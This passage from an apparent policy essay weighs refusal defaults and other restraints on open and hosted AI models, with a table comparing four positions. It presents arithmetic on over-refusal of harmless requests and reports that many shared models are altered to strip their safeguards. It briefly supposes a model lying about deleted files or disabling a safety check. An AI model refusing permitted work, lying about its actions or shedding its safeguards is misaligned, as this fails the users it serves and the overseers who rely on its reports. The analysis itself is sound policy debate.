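Suppose 100,000 people use an open model that refuses some requests by default, and 1,000 of them, including every determined attacker, switch to a copy without refusals. The default doesn't stop those attackers. If it prevents one harmful answer for every 10,000 of the remaining 99,000 people and refuses one harmless request for every 100, it prevents about 10 harmful answers and refuses 990 harmless requests. Most people would accept that tradeoff if the 10 answers were instructions for suicide, but the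 default would be hard to justify if they were rude jokes.

Defaults matter less as switching becomes easier. Sokhansanj examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* and found a growing number of models altered to avoid their safeguards. Some open models are now small enough to run on a personal device. An app maker could also install an altered model for its customers, who would then get that model's defaults without choosing them. Narayanan and colleagues wrote their essay when running an open model took more effort, so their argument is now stronger for hosted public services than for downloaded models.

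The objection fails for conduct rules because they protect the users themselves. Someone who asks a model to tidy up their files doesn't benefit if it lies about what it deleted or switches off a safety check. Hardly anyone would bother to remove these restraints, and honest users would lose the most without them.

### Applying the positions to each kind of restraint

None of the authors discusses all four kinds of restraint, so some entries in this table extend their arguments.

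| | Misuse safeguards | Content rules | Even-handedness rules | Conduct rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match or withhold | Keep them, and withhold the weights if tests of an unrestrained copy show serious danger | Leave them to the developer | Leave them to the developer | Test for dangerous behaviour before release |
| User choice | Keep them on popular web services, but not on a person's own computer | Drop them | Let each group have its own model | The model should obey its owner |
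| Public choice | Keep those the public wants, probably most | Decide by a public process, with disagreement likely | Aim for balance, as the American participants did | Honesty, and no attempts to control people |
| Narrow core | Build them into the model | Leave them to each operator | Leave them to each operator, who publishes the rules | Build them into the model |

The positions conflict less over content rules than the public debate suggests. A rule against love scenes could apply to everyone only under the public-choice view, and its supporters don't ask for one. A library and a ministry could set different rules for their own services, and people with a downloaded model could set none.

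The conflict over misuse safeguards depends on how capable the model is. None of the four positions calls for withholding a model as weak as Apertus, and all of them allow a public chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. They disagree about powerful models that people can download. That disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The open letter says it does, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Tests before release could provide better evidence.

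Better evidence wouldn't end the dispute, because the two sides also weigh freedom and risk differently. If tests showed that publishing a model added a one in 1,000 chance of an epidemic, Amodei would very likely withhold it. Someone who puts ownership first might still object that millions of people would lose a tool because of what one stranger might do. For a danger on that scale, the case for withholding seems stronger, since the epidemic's victims would have had no say in the risk.

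Whether a model should be even-handed is a separate question of values. Hartford wants Democrats and Republicans each to have a model that suits them, whereas the participants in the Anthropic experiment wanted one model that presents all sides. Both are possible if a state-run service aims for balance and people remain free to build partisan models themselves. People who think partisan models will divide society further may dislike this, but a government that tried to prevent such models would have to police political opinion on private computers.

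Conduct rules have the widest support, though some of them conflict with Hartford's demand that a model should never argue with its owner. An owner who orders a model to deceive a customer harms someone else. In a public service, the state could give such an order, and a model trained to refuse to lie for its operator would then protect citizens from their own government. This is a good reason to put honesty in the core rather than leave it to each ministry.
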